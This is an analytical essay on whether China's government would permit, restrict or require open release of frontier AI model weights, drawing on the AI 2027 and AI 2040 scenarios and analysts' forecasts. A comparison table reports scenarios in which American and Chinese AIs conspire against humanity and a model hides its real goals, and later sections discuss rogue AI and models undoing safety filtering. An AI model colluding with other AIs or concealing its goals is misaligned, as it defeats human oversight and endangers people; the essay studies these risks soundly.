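The most direct criticism of *AI 2027* on this subject came soon after its publication, when the LessWrong post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t…* objected that such stories leave out open models. It notes that *AI 2027* uses the term "open source" only once, for something activists talk about. Another 2025 scenario, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, does not mention open models at all. The omission matters particularly for China because it leaves out much of what Chinese developers do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

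The post's main objection is that dangerous abilities would reach the public after a delay even if open models never caught up. In the slowdown ending, an OpenBrain model in February 2028 can plan the creation of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models were a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029. North Korea, Iran and Russia might never train a frontier model, but they could run an open one that was a year behind. Slowing the leading companies could make this danger worse, because defences that depend on superintelligent AI would arrive later.

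Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he and his co-authors had thought about open models a little but had limited space. He could imagine "some minor lab somewhere" releasing the equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028, but did not think this was guaranteed, given the obvious risks. He argued that by then superintelligent systems would be able to find terrorists who used the model and limit any damage. In the race ending, he said, these systems would also attack rivals that posed a real threat, including other companies. He was not confident about any of this and invited critics to write their own version.

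He replies that a model a year behind would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, because AI would improve so fast once it does the research. That is plausible for competition with OpenBrain, which by September 2027 in the scenario makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It is less convincing for everyone else. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in 2026. Four months before September 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-3, which already programs better than any person. A company or government with nothing comparable would find such a model extremely useful, however far it was behind OpenBrain's latest.

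The lag might not stay at four months. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, so outsiders cannot learn from the models' outputs, and its research speeds up faster than theirs. A slower takeoff would leave open models relevant for longer. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027. They move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 when they allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 75% of the predicted pace, without that allowance, it would run from about August 2027 to November 2028.

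Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, did give a reason to leave open models aside. In a passage from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, quoted in the LessWrong post, he expected "far more divergence" between countries, and between closed and open models, over the next couple of years. He reasoned that the leading laboratories made nearly all the important discoveries and had stopped publishing them. His prediction was mostly wrong through 2026. He seems to have underestimated how much Chinese developers could discover themselves, learn from one another or obtain from the outputs of American models. His argument may apply better in a period when companies hide their best models as well as their discoveries.

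The post was also wrong about who would keep open models near the frontier. It cited Meta as an example of a company "extremely ideologically committed" to open release, but Meta has since turned to closed models, and Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open ones.

### Public research and guarded weights in *AI 2040*

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which presents a policy called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They delay it until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

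Under Plan A, research is public, but the weights of at least the strongest models are not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, describes how Alibaba, DeepSeek and the American companies keep training models and selling access to them, but only in data centres that both governments can inspect. The two countries set a shared limit on the models' abilities and raise it together. By the mid-2030s the models are as capable as the greatest human experts. Their data centres have such slow outside connections that copying out the weights would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices.

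A Chinese company that published the weights of such a model would defeat the plan. The plan's safety depends on keeping the AI inside buildings it cannot leave, and on limiting what either government could do with chips it had hidden from inspectors, which the plan estimates at about 1.5% of the existing stock. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that a secret project on those chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Starting from a published expert-level model would presumably shorten that time considerably.

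Plan A nearly reverses current Chinese practice. DeepSeek and its competitors publish weights but withhold much of their training data and methods, whereas under Plan A they would publish the methods and keep the weights secure. Chinese officials could describe either policy as support for openness. A commitment to "open source" in a future US–China agreement would therefore mean little until the two governments specified what companies had to share.

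In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objected to making the research public, arguing that somebody might use it to find a way to run superintelligent AI on modest hardware, where inspectors would never see it. One of the authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would also weaken the deal, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

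The plan is weakest as evidence about politics. *AI 2040* gives it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. Alexander defends the scenario on the grounds that it assumes wisdom only on the part of the American government, while China has to behave believably.

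The forecast for China is therefore that Beijing would accept an agreement if Washington offered one that neither side could easily cheat on. Alexander's reasons are that China shares some of the worries about safety and disruption, and that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The second reason would no longer apply if a Chinese company took the lead, and Beijing might then be less willing to accept either the ceiling or the duty to publish its research.

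### How far the scenarios agree

The table compares how the two AI Futures Project scenarios treat Chinese weights.

| Scenario | Chinese lag | Role of the Chinese state | Release decision | Reason offered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, up to the split | 6 months, then 2 | Nationalises research | Not considered | None | DeepCent uses its models in secret |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 3 months in November 2027 | Seeks a pause, then joins an arms race | Not considered | None | American and Chinese AIs conspire against humanity |
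| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | None in December 2027, then behind again | Controls DeepCent and negotiates with the US | Refuses Americans access to the weights | Suspects a trick | China fails to detect its model's real goals |
| *AI 2040* | Behind until the deal, then catches up | Regulates AI jointly with the US | Publishes research, guards the strongest models | Safety and mutual inspection | Superintelligence waits until 2040 |

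Only *AI 2040* gives reasons for its treatment of weights. The most capable Chinese models stay private in all four rows, but this agreement is weak evidence because Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on both scenarios. The scenarios share assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself and how closely governments will become involved. If those assumptions are wrong, the scenarios could both be wrong in the same way.

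The European think tank CFG sets out five scenarios that differ in how fast AI advances and whether one developer or many control it. It concludes that open-weight models help innovation and prevent a concentration of power, but that societies need strong defences against their misuse. In the slowest scenario, The Plateau, a shortage of training data holds back progress, and Europe builds on open models as American investment stalls. Rapid progress in 2026 has made this scenario look unlikely.

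Anthropic describes two possible situations in 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead, partly because they have tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. In the other, China competes near the frontier. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and wants those policies, so its scenarios are partly an argument for them. They still illustrate how American policy affects how far China lags behind the US, and therefore how much a Chinese release would give away.

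Much of the best-known writing about the race proposes strategies rather than describing scenarios. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) says nobody has publicly worked through other proposals, including *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* (a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang), in as much detail. AI Futures Project cites *Superintelligence Strategy* for the argument that something like nuclear deterrence could operate between countries developing AI. Open weights would complicate this, because a government's threat to sabotage a rival's data centre is much less effective if copies of the model are already running in a hundred others.

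American and European organisations wrote all these works, and they may misjudge what the Chinese leadership fears or wants. Chinese writers would have difficulty correcting them in public. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined articles and posts from the first days after AI 2027 was published and found that many omitted China, DeepCent and the race with America, while others softened the passages on Chinese espionage. A story published in China about the Party leadership's decisions on superintelligence would presumably raise the same sensitivities.

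Beijing's choice would be hardest to predict if a Chinese company led in automated research while it was still private and its founder still wanted to publish. Neither AI Futures Project scenario includes this case. DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain once, in the slowdown ending, but never leads. A scenario that included it would be more informative, because its writer would have to decide whether officials let the automatic licence go through.

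## Would Beijing permit, restrict or require release

Most analysts who published forecasts in 2026 expect Beijing to keep allowing open weights in general but to delay or withhold some of the strongest models. They disagree about when these restrictions would begin and what would cause them. None appears to have published a probability that Beijing would forbid the release of a model able to automate AI research, and none predicts that the state will force companies to release weights. If Beijing wanted to pool the country's research effort, it could make Chinese developers share models with one another while keeping the weights from foreigners.

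### What analysts expect

Webster expects officials to curb releases only when risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the benefits. They can reduce many dangers without a ban, such as by having developers exclude hazardous training data. His forecast fits the releases so far, but it is hard to test because outsiders cannot see how the leadership weighs risks against benefits. He also suspects that foreigners keep predicting a crackdown because of their own theories about the Party, much as American scholars kept asking when China would become a democracy.

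In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect companies to release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Their evidence comes mainly from Chinese scholars, including Chen Bing of Nankai University, who proposed the three tiers at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a "negative list" that would bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The October export draft sorts technologies into classes, but its automatic licence is much milder than the review Chen wanted for frontier models.

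Only one of these forecasts has a date. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, expect gradual restrictions to begin around late 2028. They think restriction will make sense for Beijing once three conditions hold:

- Hundreds of Chinese developers have shrunk to between five and eight large ones, which the state can coordinate.
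- Foreign customers depend so much on Chinese cloud services that they would pay for access if free downloads stopped.
- American companies have lost much of their power to charge high prices, and other countries' open models can keep prices down without China's help.

The first condition seems unnecessary for the largest models, since only a handful of Chinese companies can train them and the commerce ministry had already called in three by July. The other two conditions concern when restricting releases would make the most commercial sense. A government afraid of giving away a research lead would not wait for foreign customers to become dependent, so the 2028 date could be too late if a model able to replace AI researchers arrived sooner.

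Other analysts predict how policy will change but not when. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, predicts a mix of open and closed models. It also reports Sheehan's view that open source has too many political advantages for the Party to drop it, although his own notes on Xi's July speech leave more room for a reversal. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the same speech, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. After the October draft, Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply of open models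 but was not doing so.

Predictions that Chinese AI would become closed have a poor record so far. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that commercial pressure was pushing developers away from open weights. Within four months, Moonshot had published Kimi K3 and Alibaba had released the weights of a Max model for the first time. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison 2026) took the reported July meetings as a sign that China was choosing to guard its best technology, but the draft that followed made publication easy. These forecasts may still be right about stronger models.

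The published probabilities are about model capabilities. In April, forecasters at Sentinel expected, on average, that an open-source model would match Claude Mythos by 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Such forecasts help estimate when Beijing will face the decision, but not how likely it is to permit, restrict or require release.

### Political control at home

Webster thinks the risk of dissidents using open models to organise a revolt is unlikely to decide whether the Party restricts them, though people often suggest it will. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of Chinese people has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and developers train the models to observe some political limits. The strongest models also need hardware that a small group could hardly buy or run unnoticed.

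Research automation would change this only a little. A group with a model that can automate research could use it to remove the political training or build a new model without any, but it would still need many chips and a way to reach the public. If Beijing were mainly afraid of dissidents, export controls would be the wrong remedy, because they stop foreigners from getting a model, not Chinese citizens. It would stop companies from publishing weights inside China too.

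### Attacks on Chinese systems

Many analysts consider hacking the most likely reason for a restriction. Witzke's July warning, which Shen reported, assumes that open Chinese models will pose hacking and biological risks close to those of Mythos. Trivium China (2026) described two ways that releasing such a model could hurt China. Americans without access to the best American models could use the Chinese one to attack Chinese targets, or attackers could use it against a third country, which would then blame China.

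Witzke's premise has since come largely true for one kind of hacking. Anthropic's researchers gave several models 100 tasks exploiting flaws in software. According to a passage Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that anyone could download GLM-5.3 by 22 October. Beijing had therefore tolerated the release of a model close to Mythos Preview in this skill. Mythos Preview was about six months old by then, so defenders had already had some time to repair the flaws it could find.

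Webster offers another explanation for this tolerance. A hacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model, and the American government already has better tools than any Chinese release would give it. An open model adds a new danger only if some attackers have everything except the model, and officials may doubt that there are many of them.

A serious attack could quickly lead Beijing to restrict releases. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that governments refuse to pay for protection against a coming danger, then overreact after the first disaster. He expects a costly hack or a small biological attack to lead to a ban on open models. He is writing about politics in general, and his examples are mostly American. However, Webster also reports a view that a major incident could make Beijing stop the most advanced releases.

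Research automation would make this danger harder to mitigate. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro, so an outsider who wants to restore the skill has to know how to retrain the model. If the model were good at AI research, it could do much of that work. The same applies to dangerous biological knowledge, which Webster expects developers to limit by filtering training data and teaching models to refuse. His forecast of continued release depends heavily on such measures, so it is less reliable for a model that could help undo them.

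### Loss of control

The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) made an early argument for this trigger. A recent Party plenum had listed rogue AI among the gravest threats to the country, which, the article argued, was hard to reconcile with letting anyone with a server obtain a powerful model. Chinese companies published much stronger models over the next two years, so the leadership evidently saw no contradiction at those models' level of ability.

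Beijing may also think it will have time to react. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI starts behaving in unexpected and dangerous ways, the Americans will probably find out first, because their models are ahead. China could then block the next release or ask for specific safeguards. This plan is sensible for a country about six months behind if the Americans publish what goes wrong.

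The plan works less well for research automation. American companies could keep their best research systems for their own staff, so Beijing might never hear of a near-accident. If AI had greatly sped up research, the Chinese model might also fail in ways the older American one had not. And if a Chinese company took the lead, it would have no one ahead of it to learn from.

Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's collection, could not tell whether the reported talks on restricting access came from worry about AI behaving badly or about know-how leaking abroad. The rules for unpublished models could help settle this, because a company can lose control of an AI system on its own servers without releasing it. If officials feared this most, they would want to inspect the automated research inside DeepSeek or Alibaba as well as the weights those companies publish. The October draft contains only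 trade controls, which fits a worry about leakage better.

### Giving away a lead

Tan argues that limiting foreign access would be the "logical extension" of a strategy that treats AI as a national resource. The Strategist argues that the same logic would apply if Chinese models overtook American ones, and expects China to be less willing to share a frontier model "of unprecedented power". It also cites Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, who wrote in People's Daily in May 2025 that open and closed models were "two legs" for the industry, serving both its development and national security. This argument assumes that the state protects technologies in which it has an advantage and that publishing would give the advantage away. The rare-earth magnet ban supports the first assumption, but the second is mostly untrue while Chinese models trail the best American ones.

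Research automation is more directly relevant to this trigger than to the others. Alexander recalls that he and other early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open feared that anyone who obtained an advanced AI system could become a frontier laboratory. He is less worried now because people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it the way a frontier laboratory would. A model that could replace AI researchers would bring back much of that danger, at least from recipients with enough chips.

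Kotasthane and colleagues point out that China never restricted exports of solar panels, even when it dominated the market, because it profited from their use around the world. But the October draft proposes controls on 12 solar technologies, while still letting companies sell the panels. Arguably, an ordinary open model is comparable to a panel, while a model that designs its own successors is closer to the technology for making panels.

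If a foreign laboratory used a Chinese model to speed up its research, there would be no attack or accident to alarm the public. Chinese officials would have to foresee the loss and act before the release. If Alexander is right that governments act mainly after a disaster, they might allow it. But China's export-control officials are an exception, since their job is to stop transfers before any harm occurs.

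### Reasons to keep permitting release

Open models give Beijing influence in countries that cannot build their own. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang cite, expects those countries to accept Chinese technical standards along with the models, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". This case for openness is weaker for the largest models, and it also depends on US policy. In 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. If American companies could no longer host Chinese models, Beijing would lose a smaller market by withholding them, though that market would still include the rest of the world.

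Restricting releases could give Beijing influence, but only if foreigners had no good substitute. Kotasthane and colleagues think that if other countries' developers could match the withheld models within months, China would lose users and gain nothing. If matching them took 12 to 18 months, Beijing could use access to bargain.

Free Chinese models also limit what American companies can charge, and so how much they can spend on the next generation. Kotasthane and colleagues accept that American companies still get premium prices for their newest models. Beijing could keep up most of the pressure on prices by releasing models that are a few months old, because a business that wants a cheap assistant rarely needs the best one. Once research ability mattered most, the little extra pressure from releasing the newest models would hardly justify giving that ability away.

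A third reason is that Chinese developers depend on one another's releases. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares them to a study group in which everyone builds on the others' public work. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes a similar theory in which a country leads through wide adoption and constant improvement rather than a single breakthrough model. Chinese ministries, banks and the army also want weights they can run offline, and domestic chipmakers want models they can adapt their chips to. These are strong reasons to share weights inside China, but they don't require making them available to foreigners.

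Finally, a country that is behind loses little by publishing. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to threaten China with a large model, and that the one country with enough, the United States, already has stronger models. This probably best explains why officials have been so relaxed. But a release would still help American companies that lack a research model as good, and the argument no longer applies once a Chinese model is the best.

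Even if Beijing permitted open releases, companies might not release their models. Technicians at Moonshot said in May 2026 that the company's researchers favoured open models while its marketing staff wanted the higher revenue of closed ones, according to the Strategist article.

### Whether the state would require release

The best argument for compulsory publication is that China has too few chips and top researchers for several companies to build the same thing in secret. Suppose three developers have 100 units of computing power each, and each uses 30 to train a similar research model. If one of them trained the model and the state made it publish the weights, the other two would together save 60 units, a fifth of the total. The state would also prevent any one company from becoming too powerful through private control of an automated research workforce.

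A second argument for release is that if Beijing expected an American company to win the race, it might prefer everybody to have a good research model rather than that company alone. However, the figures in *AI 2027* suggest that publishing might mainly help other American companies catch up. This argument therefore holds only if Beijing fears one dominant company more than it fears American industry as a whole.

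Developers would also have less reason to spend billions on a model if the state could make them give it away, so the state would probably have to pay them. ChinaTalk would be "very surprised" if the government spent the billions needed to subsidise open models, because the government prefers to invest in hardware. Kotasthane and colleagues mention that Beijing's semiconductor fund raised $47.5 billion in 2024. This suggests that Beijing could afford the subsidies, but the money was for chips, which supports ChinaTalk's point about priorities.

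Official language also suggests that Beijing is unlikely to require release. The Strategist reports that the chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the July conference called an open-source ecosystem important but also asked governments to respect companies' independent choices. An order to release would be hard to enforce, because a company could publish a weaker model and call it its best, or release the weights but withhold the software and training methods that make the model useful for research.

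### Sharing among Chinese developers only

The state could get nearly all the benefits of pooling if companies shared weights privately instead of publishing them. In the example, the other two companies would still save the same 60 units. Chen's proposal might allow this, because it would let developers open core technology "in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope", which could mean sharing it with a list of approved companies.

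Sharing of this kind would have to be private. If a company posted the weights on a Chinese website that blocked foreign visitors, anyone abroad with a contact in China could still get a copy. Private sharing also carries a risk, because a model held by ten companies could leak from any of them. It would be safer to keep the weights in one data centre and let approved developers use the model there, though they could not examine or retrain it as freely.

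The companies would probably resist being forced to share. They compete for the same customers, and the leading company would be helping its rivals overtake it. They share now because each chooses what to publish and gains publicity from it. If sharing were compulsory, the leading company might slow its work or hide its best results, as firms often do when they expect to lose the profits from an invention. The state could reduce this risk by paying the developer or giving it more chips.

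### Outcomes between permission and a ban

Beijing has several milder options and could combine them. Kotasthane and colleagues think plausible restrictions include a six-month delay, licences for models above a certain size or ability, and better access for countries in Chinese-led organisations.

| Outcome | What foreigners would get | Main weakness for a model that automates research |
|---|---|---|
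| Delayed release | The full weights, some months later | The delay has to be long enough to protect a lead |
| Smaller versions | Weights of a weaker model | A good small model may still speed up research |
| Removal of dangerous abilities | Weights without, for example, hacking skill | Research ability is hard to separate from coding and reasoning |
| Domestic-only access | No weights, unless they leak | Loses foreign users and depends on secrecy |
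| Hosted access | Answers, but no weights | Foreign laboratories could still buy research work |

A delay would change current practice least, since Moonshot already waits about twelve days. Open models have recently lagged closed ones by about four months on average, so a six-month delay would put them roughly ten months behind. Businesses might accept this for a while, but developers abroad would have more reason to switch to open models from other countries.

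Developers can also hold back components outside the model, such as the software that lets it use tools. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that a company could publish weights that reason well while withholding what lets the model act. This would do little to limit the model's use in research, because outsiders can supply their own tools, as they did when they ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code.

The October draft would not require a licence for hosted access, as AsiaOne reported, but hosted access is a poor substitute for open weights in markets that distrust China. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API".

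Any rule that separates dangerous models from safe ones also needs a reliable test. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that officials will sometimes misjudge a model, and that a model cleared under a badly set threshold will spread around the world. Research ability would be especially hard to test, since the value of an experiment may become clear only months later. Officials who knew this might prefer delaying releases to setting a threshold, because a delay would give them time to discover a mistake.

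### Signs that would favour one forecast over another

| Sign | Forecast it would favour |
|---|---|
| The final export catalogue keeps the automatic licence for open-sourcing | Continued permission |
| The ministries publish a rule on self-improving AI or automated research | Restriction of the strongest models |
| Several developers begin to wait months before publishing weights | Delayed release |
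| A developer publishes a small model but not its flagship, and other developers do the same | Smaller versions |
| Regulators demand tests of models that companies use only internally | Restriction because of loss of control |
| The state sets up a research model or data centre for approved companies | Domestic-only sharing |
| Cheap computing or state investment becomes conditional on publishing weights | A move towards required release |
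| A Chinese model leads the world in AI research and its weights still appear | Continued permission, even at the frontier |

The timing of these signs would matter as much as the signs themselves. If one company stopped publishing just before it sold shares, the most likely cause would be financial. If Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all postponed releases in the same month, despite their different finances and products, an official request would be a better explanation. A long delay for a model that excelled at AI research but not at hacking would be even stronger evidence of such a request, because neither the companies' safety rules nor the worries officials reportedly raised in July would easily explain it.
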